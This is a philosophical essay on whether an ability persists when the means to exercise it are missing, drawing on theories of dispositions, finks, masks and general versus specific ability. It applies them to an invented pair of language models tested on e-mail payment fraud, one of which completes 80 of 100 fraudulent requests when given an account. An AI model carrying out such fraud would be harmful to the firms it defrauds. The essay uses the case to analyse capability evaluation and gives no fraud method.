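# Is an ability absent when the means to exercise it are missing?

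## Abilities that are not exercised, and what "hidden" can mean

A tennis player who is miles from any court, with no racquet or ball, cannot serve. But she has trained for years, so it is also true that she is able to serve. Philosophers have long studied how both statements can be true, mostly because of free will. Many hold that a person acts freely only if she was able to do something else, so whether she acted freely depends on what "able" means. The same problem now arises in AI safety. When a company deploys a language model without the tools that a harmful act would require, someone has to decide whether the model lacks the harmful capability or has it but cannot use it.

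The tennis player example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), which defines an *ability* as a power that relates an agent to an action. A glass has powers but no abilities, because it is not an agent. Some of people's powers are not abilities either, because they don't involve an action. Understanding a French sentence is not normally an action, so the power to understand French is not an ability, though the power to speak it is. For AI models the usual word is *capability*, and we can ask how a missing tool affects a capability without deciding whether a model is an agent.

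Abilities resemble *dispositions*, which are properties tied to what a thing would do under certain conditions. A fragile glass, for example, would break if someone struck it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour is ever necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. A glass can be fragile for fifty years without ever breaking. Abilities can also exist without being exercised. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* describes the ability to play the piano as something that can lie dormant and still be there to call upon. She adds that many human dispositions, such as getting angry when provoked, are not abilities. Whether abilities are nonetheless a kind of disposition is a question for theories of ability.

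The trained player far from the court has what philosophers call a *general ability* to serve, which a person can have even when her present circumstances prevent her from exercising it. When she is at the service line with a racquet and a ball, and nothing prevents her from serving, she also has the *specific ability*. The English word "can" covers both. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle 2022) starts from a passage in which J. L. Austin distinguishes three uses of the word. "He can" may mean that he has the ability, that he only has the chance, or that he has both, here and now. In the second sense, a British citizen can apply for a British passport even if he could never fill in the form.

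Kittle keeps the general sense of ability, even for people who cannot act at the moment, because it separates them from people who never learned how. The philosopher Alfred Mele wrote that he was able to golf but not able to golf just then, because he was in his office, which was too small for a golf course. If the second claim cancelled the first, we could not distinguish him from someone in the same office who had never learned to golf.

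A general ability may be one that a person can exercise only in very specific conditions. Kittle imagines a man, Marvin, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while one particular song is playing. His ability is very restricted, but it is still general, since he has it even when nobody is playing the song.

Kadri Vihvelin, who writes on free will, draws a second distinction, between narrow and wide abilities. A *narrow ability* depends only on a person's internal constitution, so exact physical duplicates under the same laws of nature would have the same narrow abilities. A *wide ability* depends on both constitution and surroundings. Kittle, in *Abilities to do otherwise*, retells Vihvelin's example of two equally good cyclists. Selene is awake and sober, while Tom has just finished a bottle of vodka and can hardly stand. Both have the skill to ride, but only Selene has the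 narrow ability. If she is then locked in her house without a key, she keeps the narrow ability but loses the wide one.

Narrow and general abilities often go together, but a person can have the general ability without the narrow one. Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act* takes an example from Vihvelin, a pianist with broken fingers. She hasn't forgotten how to play, so on Vihvelin's usage she keeps the general ability. But her hands are part of her constitution, so she lacks the narrow ability until they heal. The tennis player without a racquet keeps the narrow ability too, because nothing about her has changed.

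### Why an act does not occur

When a player does not serve, an observer sees much the same thing whatever the reason. The reasons are very different, though, and each roughly corresponds to a reason a glass might not break.

| Why nothing happens | The serve | The glass |
|---|---|---|
| The competence is missing | She never learned to serve | It is a steel cup |
| There is no attempt | She stands at the line and chooses not to serve | Nobody strikes it |
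| The means are missing | She has no racquet and no ball | There is nothing near that could strike it |
| Something blocks the process (a *mask*) | A friend catches her arm at every swing | Styrofoam packing absorbs the blow |
| The power would vanish at the crucial moment (a *fink*) | A sorcerer wipes out her training as she tosses the ball | It turns to steel just before the blow |

*Means* here are whatever tools, materials, access or surroundings the act requires. The last two rows need more explanation, because they come from philosophers' attempts to define dispositions. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis rejected the obvious definition, the "simple conditional analysis", on which a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. He credited C. B. Martin with the refutation. The glass that would turn to steel is ordinary, fragile glass as it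 stands on the table, but it would not break if someone struck it, because it would be steel by the time the blow landed. So the glass is fragile even though the conditional is false. Martin's own example was an electrical wire attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire. On one setting, the device makes a live wire go dead at that moment. On the other, it makes a dead wire live, so the trial creates the power that an observer might think it had revealed.

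The packed glass is another counterexample to the same definition. It is fragile but would survive a blow, and unlike the finked glass, it stays fragile during and after the blow. Turyn explains in *On dispositional masks* that the finked glass stays whole because it lost its disposition, while the masked glass stays whole because something interrupted the causal chain that normally leads from blow to breakage. Masks also come in degrees. A lid on a cup of tea keeps in most of the heat, and bubble wrap might cut a glass's chance of breaking from 100% to 10%.

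A missing racquet is neither a fink nor a mask. When someone strikes the packed glass, the blow starts a process that the packing stops. When the player has no racquet, no serve starts, so there is nothing to stop. Kittle makes this point about walking, which requires a fairly hard surface and enough downward force to keep the walker from floating off. He calls such requirements *minimal preconditions*, conditions without which nobody, however skilled, could perform the action. A tennis serve, for example, requires a ball. An astronaut who moves her legs back and forth in empty space isn't walking at all, even badly. In Kittle's most extreme case, the universe shrinks around a man until he has just enough room to survive and none to walk in. Kittle argues that nothing has finked or masked the man's ability to walk; the ability has no application in the place he is in.

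The player's serve isn't tested even if she tries to serve without a racquet. Suppose she reaches into her bag for the racquet, not knowing that the bag is empty. This is an attempt of a sort, but it fails because she can't find a racquet. The conditions for testing her serve never arise, so her case is much closer to that of the glass that nobody strikes, and closer still to that of Vetter's vase, which stays fragile when no one is near enough to hit it.

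In practice, missing means and masks can be hard to tell apart. Clarke gives three ways in which a competent guitarist can lack the wide ability to play: there is no guitar nearby, the only guitar is in a closet that won't open, or a "guitar bully" will tackle anyone who reaches for it. In the first case, the means are missing. The bully comes nearest to a mask, since he acts only when the guitarist makes a move to play. The closet could count as either, depending on whether fetching the guitar is part of the attempt. All three take away the wide ability, so saying only that it is absent leaves open whether something is missing or something is in the way. Both can be true at once. Turyn points out that bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass. Similarly, a chat model might have no e-mail account and also sit behind a content filter (software that blocks certain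 outputs), in which case removing the filter would still not let it send e-mail.

Some philosophers would deny that the contrast exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions attributes to Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen the view that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but has a different disposition, to break when struck *without packing*. A mask is then another unmet condition, like a missing racquet. One answer is that an exact duplicate of the glass, standing unpacked beside it, is plainly fragile, and that packing cannot change what a thing is like in itself. This answer works only for those who already accept that dispositions depend on nothing outside the thing. Turyn gives a better answer. If the laws of nature involve any chance, a wrapped glass will sometimes break and a bare one will sometimes survive the same fall, and no list of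 further conditions will remove the exceptions. His argument makes it hard to do without the idea of a mask. The dispute does not affect the glass that nobody strikes, which counts as fragile even on the simple conditional analysis because it would break if someone struck it.

### Two senses of "hidden"

People sometimes call a power that does not show itself "hidden", and the word has two meanings that are easy to run together.

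In one sense, a power is hidden when its bearer has it but cannot exercise it in its current situation. The tennis player's serve is hidden in this sense while she is away from the court, even if everyone at her club knows exactly how good it is. The same is true of the fragility of a glass packed in a crate marked FRAGILE.

In the other sense, an ability is hidden when it is present but observers have not detected it. A woman at a dinner party may be fluent in French without the other guests knowing, because the conversation is in English. Nothing prevents her from speaking French in her next sentence.

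An ability can be hidden because the surroundings lack what is needed to exercise it, or because somebody doesn't know about it. Both are true when a tennis player moves to a town with no courts and never mentions the sport. Supplying a missing racquet ends the first kind of hiddenness, while looking at her old match results may end the second. In either case, watching what someone does is a poor guide to what she can do. Turyn similarly argues that what actually happens cannot by itself settle whether a disposition is masked, since that depends partly on what would happen in events that never take place.

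### Models A and B

In this invented example, a company deploys two language models, A and B. Each runs in a chat window, where it can reply to users in text but cannot send e-mail. The harmful act is payment fraud by e-mail, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier and asks a firm's accounts department to send the next payment to a new bank account.

Before deployment, testers gave each model an e-mail account and the same instructions, and ran 100 trials with each model. Adding the account did not change anything inside either model.

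| | With an e-mail account | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 100 | 0 |
| Model B | 2 of 100 | 0 |

*Fraudulent payment requests completed. Invented figures.*

In deployment, the records of A and B are the same, and they would be the same even after a million conversations. Neither model has the specific ability to complete the request from the chat window, and neither has the wide ability. What, if anything, does A have that B lacks?

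The obvious candidate is a general ability, which Mele has even in his office and someone who never learned to golf lacks. A's 20 failures don't count much against A having one, since good golfers miss easy putts. B's two successes are harder to interpret. In a thin sense of "able", people are able to do whatever they do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities gives the example of someone who rolls a six with a fair die. B's successes may be luck of that kind, or they may come from a real but feeble capability, and two successes in a hundred trials are too few to tell which.

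The models must differ internally, because the account, the instructions and the task were the same for both, and a gap of 78 trials in 100 is far too wide to be luck. This doesn't settle whether A is capable of payment fraud in its chat window. Perhaps A has only one part of the capability there, and the e-mail account is the other part.

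## The view that an ability outlasts the loss of its means

One reply to that suggestion is that A, in its chat window, has the whole capability and only lacks the means to use it. On the same view, a tennis player who loses her racquet keeps her full ability to serve. Most people probably assume something like this when they say that a friend plays tennis. The arguments for this view go back to Aristotle.

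### The builder who stops for a rest

The Megarians, a Greek philosophical school, held that a thing can act only while it is acting, so a man who is not building cannot build. Aristotle, in *Metaphysics Book 9 (Θ)*, replied that to be a builder is to be able to build, so on the Megarian view a man would stop being a builder whenever he rested. People acquire an art such as building by learning it, and they lose it through forgetting, accident or the passage of time. A builder who rests has not lost his art in any of these ways. He can start building again straight away, and the Megarians cannot explain how he got his art back. Aristotle added that on their view people would go blind and deaf many times a day, and anyone who sat down would never be able to get up.

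This is a good argument that having a power differs from using it, but it doesn't yet show that the player without a racquet can serve. A builder at rest still has his bricks and tools beside him, so someone could accept everything Aristotle said against the Megarians and still hold that the builder loses his power when thieves take the bricks. Aristotle's list of ways to lose an art does carry over to the player. She has forgotten nothing, she has had no accident, and little time has passed. Aristotle did mention one loss that would happen outside the artist, the destruction of the art's object, but he dismissed it because that object, presumably not a particular heap of bricks, lasts forever.

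In *Metaphysics* Theta 5, Aristotle considered whether the definition of a power should include the words "if nothing external prevents it". He thought they would add nothing, because a power is already a power to act under certain conditions, and those conditions exclude hindrances. So a builder's power might be a power to build *given bricks*, which the builder could have in an empty yard. But in the same chapter Aristotle wrote that an agent has such a power when the thing to be acted on is present and in a suitable state, and that otherwise the agent will not be able to act. This seems to make the bricks a condition for having the power at all. The view that a player keeps her ability without a racquet requires the first reading, on which what she has is the ability to play given a racquet.

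### Would she serve if she tried?

The best-known modern theory is the conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in David Hume's work of 1748 and which G. E. Moore revived in the early twentieth century. In its simplest form:

*S can A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.*

To apply this analysis, we imagine the person trying in a situation otherwise as close as possible to the actual one. If the player who is miles from a court tried to serve, she would still be miles away with no racquet and wouldn't succeed, so the analysis implies that she lacks the ability. Jaster (2020) makes the same objection in *Agents' Abilities* using the example of a gymnast on a shaky boat, who would fall over if she attempted a handstand but still has the general ability to do one. Hume allowed his "hypothetical liberty" only to people who are not prisoners in chains, which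 suggests that he meant something closer to the specific ability.

There is an obvious repair, which is to mention the opportunity:

*S can A if and only if S would A if S tried to A and had the opportunity to A.*

We now imagine the player trying to serve on a court, with a racquet and a ball, and she succeeds. In the same situation, a person who never learned to serve would hit the ball into the net. So the repaired analysis gives the right answer for both.

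But "opportunity" needs a definite meaning. Jaster discusses a similar clause from Bruce Aune, who added "and nothing interferes" to the conditional, and reports a difficulty Michael Fara raised about dispositions. A kazoo is disposed to buzz when someone blows through it, but it won't buzz if someone has stuffed it with paper, waxed its reed or dipped the end in honey, and the list of such cases is endless. All they have in common is that something stops the kazoo from buzzing. If the clause just means "and nothing stops it", then everything has every disposition. Likewise, a man who knows no Finnish would count as able to speak it, because he would speak it if he tried and nothing, including his ignorance, stopped him.

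Jaster adds that the list of favourable conditions may differ from person to person. Two darts players each hit the bull's eye in seven cases out of ten, but each succeeds in exactly the conditions in which the other fails. They have the same ability, though no single list fits them both.

Missing means cause much less trouble for the analysis than masks do. A serve requires only a racquet, a ball and somewhere to hit it, and these requirements are the same for everybody. They are minimal preconditions in Kittle's sense. A clause that stipulates only these is not trivial, because a person can have all of them and still be unable to serve. But adding the clause doesn't make the analysis correct. J. L. Austin's golfer has his club, his ball and an easy putt. He has the ability and the opportunity to make it, and he tries, but he misses because a gust of wind carries the ball away.

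Keith Lehrer gives a different kind of counterexample. Someone offers a man a bowl of sweets that includes small round red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, since the bowl is in front of him and his hand works. But he can't choose to, so he is unable to touch them. The conditional is therefore true even though he lacks the ability. Adding an opportunity clause doesn't help, because he already has every opportunity.

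Lehrer's case matters for the player because both verdicts come from imagining an obstacle away. Imagining a racquet in the player's hand changes nothing about her, but when we imagine the man choosing a sugar ball, we imagine him without the aversion that was the whole reason he couldn't take one. This gives a defender of the player's ability a principled reason to add what is missing around the agent but leave the agent unchanged. In ordinary speech, we don't always leave the agent unchanged. Jaster points out that in one good sense a world-famous juggler can still juggle while she is in a coma, and in an equally good sense she can't.

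Requiring that the person also be *able* to try introduces another ability, and applying the conditional analysis to that ability leads to a circle or a regress. The later "act conditional analysis" has a similar gap, since it relies on an unexplained notion of which actions are "practically available" to the agent.

### Abilities as dispositions

A simple conditional analysis also fails for fragility, as the finks and masks in the previous section showed, but nobody concludes that glasses aren't fragile. Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Fara, known as the new dispositionalists, concluded from this that the conditional analysis of abilities failed because it used a simple conditional, and that abilities may still be dispositions.

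Fara's formula is the easiest to use. A person is able to A in circumstances C if and only if she has a disposition to A when she tries to A in C. If C is "on a court, with a racquet and a ball", the player has that disposition even in her kitchen, just as a glass with nobody near it is still disposed to break when struck. The opportunity clause is now part of the description of what she is disposed to do. That is close to the reading of Theta 5 that the player's defenders need.

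In her 2004 version, Vihvelin says more about what stays with the player. A person is able to do X if she has some set of intrinsic properties, B, such that if she chose to do X and kept B for long enough, her choice and B would together cause her to do X. The cause has to be complete only as far as her own properties go, so her surroundings may contribute too. Requiring her to keep B handles the case of the sorcerer who would wipe out her training as she tossed the ball, but not the case of the missing racquet. A player who tries to serve in her kitchen without a racquet does not serve, even though her training is intact, so taken literally the formula also needs an opportunity clause. Vihvelin surely doesn't want the player to fail the test, since on Vihvelin's own distinction the player keeps the narrow ability.

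Smith wrote mainly about the capacity to think and desire rationally. He considered a range of similar situations rather than a single one, and whatever in the person explains why she gets things right across them. One missed putt is therefore little evidence that a golfer lacks the ability, because she would sink it in most similar situations.

According to Vetter, the dispositionalists can treat the old counterexamples as familiar facts about dispositions. The gust of wind is a mask. Lehrer's man is like the dead wire that would become live at a touch, because he lacks the ability and would acquire it only along with the power to choose. It is less clear that the dispositionalists' formulas imply that he lacks it. Vihvelin's formula requires only *some* set of inner properties that would produce the action together with a choice, and the man's arm and hand seem to be such a set, since they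 are in order now and would remain so. Fara thinks his own account escapes the problem. Clarke doubts this, and also objects that a capacity may not be an ability in the sense that matters for free will if something would stop you from using it.

Vetter also objects that exercising an ability is not always manifesting a disposition to do something when one tries. People scratch their noses while thinking about something else, and a cyclist who nearly slips on a wet road makes a series of small corrections without choosing or trying to make any of them. Some abilities can't be exercised by trying, such as the ability to play absent-mindedly with one's jewellery. I don't think this objection supports the Megarians, or the view that having a racquet affects whether someone has the ability to play tennis.

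Her point counts against using the word "tries" in the formulas, but a theory could drop that word and still imply that the player keeps her ability.

### Counting successes

Jaster gives up single conditionals. On her success view, S has the ability to A if and only if S does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to A. This proportion is the agent's "modal success rate". An agent's track record, which covers only what has actually happened, is evidence for this rate, but a person with no track record can still have a high modal success rate.

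The context determines both which situations are relevant and how high a success rate the ability requires. Lehrer's man then causes no difficulty, because if we hold his aversion fixed, there are no situations in which he intends to take a sugar ball. *I* is therefore zero, so there is no success rate and he lacks the ability.

Suppose that 1,000 equally weighted situations represent the endless number of possible ones, and that the player intends to serve in each. She has a racquet, a ball and a court in 200 of them, and lacks at least one of these in the other 800. She serves successfully in 180 of those 200. A novice succeeds in 4 of the same 1,000 situations.

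| Situations that count as relevant | Trained player | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with the means | 180 of 200 (90%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| All of them | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) |
| Only those without the means | 0 of 800 (0%) | 0 of 800 (0%) |

*Invented figures.*

If "sufficient" means at least half, the trained player has the ability in the top row and lacks it in the other two, even though nothing about her differs between the rows.

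Lowering the threshold to 15% would let her pass on the middle row, but that row is a poor measure of anybody's ability. Its figure is her success rate when she has the means multiplied by the share of situations in which she has them (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). Suppose a much weaker player lives next door to a tennis club, has the means in 800 situations out of 1,000, and serves successfully in 30% of those. Her figure would be 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so she would count as the more able server because she lives near a court.

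The figures in the table also depend on the assumption that the trained player intends to serve even when she has no racquet, and people seldom intend what they know to be impossible. If in 760 of the 800 situations she knows what is missing and so doesn't intend to serve, those situations drop out, and her rate becomes 180 out of the remaining 240, or 75%. Requiring an intention therefore removes many of the situations without means before anyone decides whether they are relevant, but not all of them, since she will sometimes reach into her bag expecting to find a racquet.

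Jaster would clearly say that the player can still serve, since she writes that someone may have the general ability to light a match even if there is never a match around. For general abilities, she holds fixed the agent's stable and mostly intrinsic features and lets the temporary surroundings vary. But letting the racquet vary doesn't guarantee that the player has one. If it simply varies, all 1,000 situations count, as in the middle row. In one of Jaster's examples, a child can light a firecracker with the unusually easy lighter in her hand but could not work most lighters. Jaster concludes that the child lacks the general ability, because in the great majority of the relevant situations she gets a harder lighter. This assumes that she gets some lighter. The assumption is reasonable, but the player counts as able to serve only if we make it, and it isn't part of the definition of a success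 rate. Someone could accept Jaster's exact formula, count only situations without the means, and deny that the player can serve.

### Reasons to leave out the situations without means

One reason is that a player without a racquet can serve as soon as she has one on a court, with no lessons. If she had lost the ability, she would have regained in a second what took her years to acquire. So whatever she learned is still there. This argument applies Aristotle's argument about the builder to missing means.

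It doesn't quite show that what she learned is the whole ability. Jaster mentions the ability to baptise, which depends partly on the social practices around a person. If a community gave up baptism and took it up again a year later, a priest could lose that ability and regain it without relearning anything. So an ability that returns quickly may still have been lost, at least if part of it was external, and whether serving has an external part is the question at issue.

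The view also explains why people with the same means succeed at different rates. When a trained player and a novice use the same racquet on the same court, the trained player succeeds 90% of the time and the novice 2%. The racquet can't account for the difference, so it must come from something that was in the players before they picked the racquet up. This seems to me the strongest argument for the view, because people rely on this reasoning constantly.

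A coach picking a team in the changing room, where nobody is holding a racquet, needs to know who would serve well on court, and "she can serve" is the natural way to tell him. An opponent can reply that the coach only needs to know who has a lasting skill, and that a skill might be just one ingredient of an ability. An opponent who says this accepts that there is a lasting difference between the players and disputes only what to call it, and so needs another word for what the coach wants to know.

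The last reason is that exact physical duplicates seem to have the same abilities. If a copy of the player stood on a court with a racquet while the original was at home without one, it would seem odd to say that only the copy was able to serve, since the two match in every muscle and memory. But duplicates share their narrow abilities by definition, so this can't be evidence that they share all their abilities, and Jaster's examples suggest that they don't. Whether a woman can impress John depends a good deal on John, so a copy of her might fail if she met a John with different tastes.

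Jaster therefore ties general abilities to what is stable rather than to what is internal. This fits her examples better, but it makes it harder to explain why a player without a racquet keeps her general ability. A player who spends her whole life on an island without racquets lacks them as stably as she has her right arm. Jaster's remark about the matches implies that this player could still have the general ability, so stability alone cannot determine which features to hold fixed.

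### The verdict on models A and B

On this view, model A is capable of payment fraud by e-mail while it is running in its chat window. The company has taken away the e-mail account and left the capability where it was. The trials before deployment are a track record from which to estimate A's success rate in situations where it has the means: about 80%, against 2% for B. (A model may not intend or try anything in the sense these theories require; here "the model receives the instruction" takes the place of "the agent tries".)

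The reasons for thinking the player keeps the ability apply at least as well to A. If the company restored A's e-mail account, A would need no further training. Whatever makes it succeed more often than B is still inside it. Exact duplicates of people are only hypothetical, but software is routinely duplicated, and the company can run one copy of A with an e-mail account and another without one at the same time.

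The choice of relevant situations matters as much here as it did for the player. If only conversations in the chat window count, both models score zero. If one situation in ten includes an account, A's rate is 8% and B's is 0.2%. The rate reflects A's full capability only when every relevant situation includes an account.

There must also be a limit on what the company may imagine adding. Suppose someone gave B an e-mail account and a complete set of fraudulent messages, with instructions on when to send each one, and B then completed 70 requests out of 100. B, too, would succeed when it has the means. But the account and the messages are different sorts of help. Nothing can send e-mail without some access to it, whereas A managed without the messages, so the messages make up for a competence that B lacks. If "means" covers only the minimal preconditions, A has the capability in its chat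 window and B has at most a trace of it.

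## The view that there is no ability without the means

The opposing view is that neither A nor B is capable of payment fraud by e-mail while it runs in its chat window, because neither has an account to send anything from. On this view, a tennis player without a racquet is likewise unable to serve, however well she was trained. The view resembles the Megarian doctrine that Aristotle attacked but is much weaker, since it requires only that everything the act needs is at hand, not that the act is under way.

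| | Megarians | No ability without the means | Ability outlasts the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, and serving now | Able | Able | Able |
| Trained, at the line with racquet and ball, not serving | Unable | Able | Able |
| Trained, at home without a racquet | Unable | Unable | Able |
| Never learned, at the line with racquet and ball | Unable | Unable | Unable |

The two views that are still in play disagree only about the third row.

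Most of Aristotle's objections to the Megarians don't apply to the weaker view. On this view, a builder keeps his ability while he rests, and if thieves take his bricks, he is able to build again when someone returns them. Aristotle's remark that people would go blind many times a day is harder to answer. A woman who puts out her lamp every evening can't read in the dark, so on this view she loses the ability to read each time. A defender can accept this and point out that nobody would call her illiterate, because that word describes people who never learned to read, while "can't read" is also true of people who have no light.

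### Why the means might count

People often want to know what they can do because they are deciding what to do. Vetter remarks that someone who can't ride a bicycle has no reason to consider cycling when she works out how to get to the office. The same is true of an excellent cyclist whose bicycle disappeared overnight. Neither would end up cycling if she decided to. So if a person's abilities are the options she can choose from, the cyclist has lost the ability to cycle. Vetter wouldn't put it this way, since she treats abilities as fairly stable features of people and contrasts them with the opportunities that the world offers.

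Ordinary speech sometimes supports the view. Kittle quotes a narrator who swerves to avoid a crash, is "unable to complete the manoeuvre" and clips the car in front. The narrator knew how to steer, so "unable" here describes what he could do in that situation.

Another of Kittle's examples is more interesting because it concerns a lasting ability. A doctor is shocked to hear that a patient with almost useless hands can write. The patient's husband explains that they got her a special computer with a very sensitive keyboard that she touches with a "wand". Kittle classes this as a standing ability, and it surely is one, since the patient doesn't lose it whenever she puts the wand down. But she seems to have gained it through equipment. Someone could insist that she had been able to write all along, *given such a keyboard*, though that would have been a strange thing to tell the doctor before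 the computer arrived.

### Clarke's objection

In 2009, Clarke raised a related objection to the new dispositionalists, who hold that an ability, like fragility, can survive a mask or a fink. His objection, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also applies to the guitarist and the bully. It is not up to her that the bully is there or that he would tackle her. So although she has the capacity to play, it is not up to her whether she exercises it. Clarke concludes that there is an ordinary sense in which a person in this position may well be unable to act.

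Clarke was writing about things that *prevent* an act, and a missing racquet doesn't prevent anything, but his reasoning also applies here. If there is no racquet for miles, and the player has no control over that, then it isn't up to her whether she serves.

If the racquet is in her car, though, it is up to her whether she has it in five minutes. We would naturally say that she is unable to serve now but able to serve in five minutes. So the requirement should be that the means are available at the time of the act, including any the person could fetch by then.

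Having the means is not enough to make an act up to someone. In his later paper, Clarke describes a man, Sam, with a loose nerve bundle between his brain and his shoulder. The nerves are connected but would disconnect if he tried to raise his arm. Nothing around Sam is missing or in the way, but it still isn't up to him whether he raises his arm. This is consistent with the view that the means are necessary, since that view doesn't claim they are sufficient.

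According to the encyclopedia entry, the new dispositionalists can reply that the guitarist lacks the specific ability to play but has the general ability, and that their theory is about general ability.

The reply concedes Clarke's point as he stated it, since he claimed only that there is *an* ordinary sense in which the person is unable. In the abstract of his 2009 paper on PhilArchive, Clarke in turn grants that one kind of capacity to act consists in having a disposition. Both sides therefore accept that the guitarist has one kind of capacity to play but is also unable to play in an ordinary sense. The remaining issue is which of the two a given question is about.

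The answer matters for free will. Harry Frankfurt imagined an agent who chooses on her own to do one thing. An intervener stands ready to alter her brain if she is about to choose another, but he never has to. Most people think she is responsible for her choice, although she couldn't have done the other thing. The new dispositionalists answer that she could have, because the intervener, like a fink, leaves her ability in place until he acts. This reply works if responsibility requires only a general ability to do otherwise, but not if it requires the specific ability, which she lacks.

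Even philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism often think it requires more than a general ability. According to Kittle, Susan Wolf requires that nothing interfere with the agent's skills, and Vihvelin requires the opportunity as well as the narrow ability. A theory of general ability would then cover only part of what free will requires. In *Dispositional Abilities*, Whittle (2010) reached many of the same conclusions as Clarke without knowing of his paper.

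Clarke's argument shows that the player without a racquet is unable to serve in a sense that people care about, but it doesn't show that a general ability isn't an ability. It would take a further argument to show that there is no other sense, or that the other sense is secondary.

### Starting from specific ability

John Maier's theory would make the general sense of ability secondary. Philosophers usually start with the general ability and say that a person has the specific ability when she also has an opportunity. *The Agentive Modalities* (Maier 2013) instead takes as basic the *option*, a notion from decision theory. An option is, roughly, an act open to an agent at a particular time. *Options and Agency* (Maier 2022) uses options to explain ability, skill and free will.

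The trained player at the service line, with a racquet and a ball, has serving as an option. According to Maier's theory, when we say that she is able to serve while she is sitting at her kitchen table, we mean that she has this option across a certain range of circumstances. Her general ability is a pattern of options, and she still has it in the kitchen. Maier's theory therefore differs from the view that she has no ability there at all, but it treats being in a position to act as the basic case.

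An obvious worry is that this view seems to get the order of explanation backwards. If a trained player has an option that a novice with the same racquet lacks, the reason is surely something she brought with her. Maier can agree that her training explains why she has her options and still deny that the training is the ability, because the cause of a pattern of options need not be the pattern itself. So the worry isn't decisive, but the theory still has to account for the lasting difference between the players.

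The range of circumstances causes more trouble. A player who spends her whole life on an island without racquets never has the option to serve. If she still has the general ability, the range must include circumstances that never arise, chosen so that they contain racquets. Jaster's success view needed the same stipulation about which situations are relevant, and explaining ability in terms of options doesn't avoid it.

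### Keys, locks and duplicates

One argument in the previous section was that exact physical duplicates seem to have the same abilities, so a missing racquet can't take an ability away. This argument is much weaker if some powers depend on a thing's surroundings. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some do. Her best-known example is a key that has the power to open a particular door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses this power, although the key itself hasn't changed. She calls such powers *extrinsic dispositions*. Weight is another of her examples, since a suitcase weighs less on the Moon than an exact duplicate does on Earth.

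Many philosophers disagree. According to Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis all held that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that they depend only on what the thing is like in itself. They could say that the key still has its power to open locks of a certain shape, and that the locksmith changed only the door. Park defends their side with a rival definition of "extrinsic disposition", partly on the intuition that an object would have a disposition even if nothing else existed. That is plausible for a glass's fragility, but less so for a key's power to open *this* door, because the door would not exist if the key were the only object.

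Vetter has a different account of the key. In her theory, the basic kind of power is a *potentiality*, such as a glass's potential to break, and things can have potentialities together. Two people may be able to carry a sofa that neither could lift alone. The key and the door likewise have a joint potentiality for the key to open the door, which gives the key an *extrinsic potentiality* to open it. When the locksmith changes the lock, the joint potentiality is lost, and so is the key's extrinsic potentiality. This allows for both intuitions, because the key's shape belongs to the key alone, while its power to open that door always depended on the door as well.

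If McKitrick or Vetter is right, then a player and her exact duplicate need not have the same abilities. There may even be reason to doubt that duplicates match in their narrow abilities. Clarke mentions the theory that what a person can think about depends partly on her history and surroundings. On this theory, a duplicate who had never had contact with tennis might be unable to think about it, and so unable to serve *intentionally*, although her arm would move in the same way.

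All this leaves room for the view that the means matter, but doesn't establish it. A man's key has the power to open his front door even when he is ten miles away. The lock must exist and fit the key, but it doesn't have to be nearby. If the ability to serve were like this, a player would keep it while her racquet was at home, and perhaps lose it if all the racquets in the world burned. But opening *this* door involves one particular door, whereas any decent racquet will do for a serve. The key's power is closer to the player's ability to serve with her grandmother's racquet, which she does lose if that racquet burns.

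### Duties, ramps and rights

The view is more convincing on practical questions. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people have no duty to do what they are unable to do. Suppose a surgeon without instruments comes across a hiker on a mountain path who needs an operation at once. Nobody would say that the surgeon ought to operate, even though she has the training, so the "can" in this principle seems to require the means as well as the skill.

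There are two complications. If she could get instruments within the hour, she probably has a duty to send for them, while another walker who didn't know how to use them would not. So her training affects what she ought to do even while she can't operate. Losing the means also doesn't always end a duty. A man who owes £100 on Friday and gambles the money away on Thursday can't pay, but few people would say he no longer ought to. Perhaps the principle is false, or perhaps his duty depends on what he could have done while he still had the money.

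Disability is a harder test. Some philosophers hold that to have a disability is to lack certain abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version, in which these are abilities that people in the same reference class, such as human adults, ordinarily have. If ability requires the means, a woman in a wheelchair is unable to enter a library that has steps and no ramp, and she becomes able when the council builds a ramp, without any change in her. This fits the social model of disability, which British campaigners developed from the 1970s onwards and which locates her disability in the steps. On the rival view, she has always been able to enter buildings with ramps, and the council has given her an opportunity, which may be true but would be a poor answer to her complaint that she can't get into the library.

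Not every barrier disables people. Locking the library at night doesn't disable anyone who is kept out, because other adults can't enter either. The steps do disable a person who can't climb them, because most adults can.

But if disability is a lack of wide abilities, the woman may be disabled outside the library but not on the level floor inside. Some people will welcome this result. Others want "disability" to refer to something that stays with a person, so that, for instance, she qualifies for support wherever she lives. The council also needs to know who requires a ramp, which depends partly on differences between people that remain when they are away from steps.

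In her work on what governments owe their citizens, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distinguishes two kinds of "capabilities", by which she means what people are able to do and to be. *Internal capabilities* are a person's developed traits, such as those that come from an education. *Combined capabilities* are internal capabilities together with the social, political and economic conditions for using them. Educated people under a repressive regime may have the internal capability for political speech but not the combined one, since the police would arrest them for speaking. Nussbaum holds that a government should secure combined capabilities, so teaching people to argue about politics isn't enough if the government then jails them for it.

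Nussbaum's distinction supports the view in one respect, because the kind of capability that matters most for justice includes a person's surroundings. But she also uses the word "capability" for the internal kind. She keeps the two apart because they call for different remedies. A country whose people lack the internal capability for politics needs schools, and a country whose people have it but cannot exercise it needs to change its laws. If we said only that people in both countries were unable to take part in politics, we would not know which remedy to choose.

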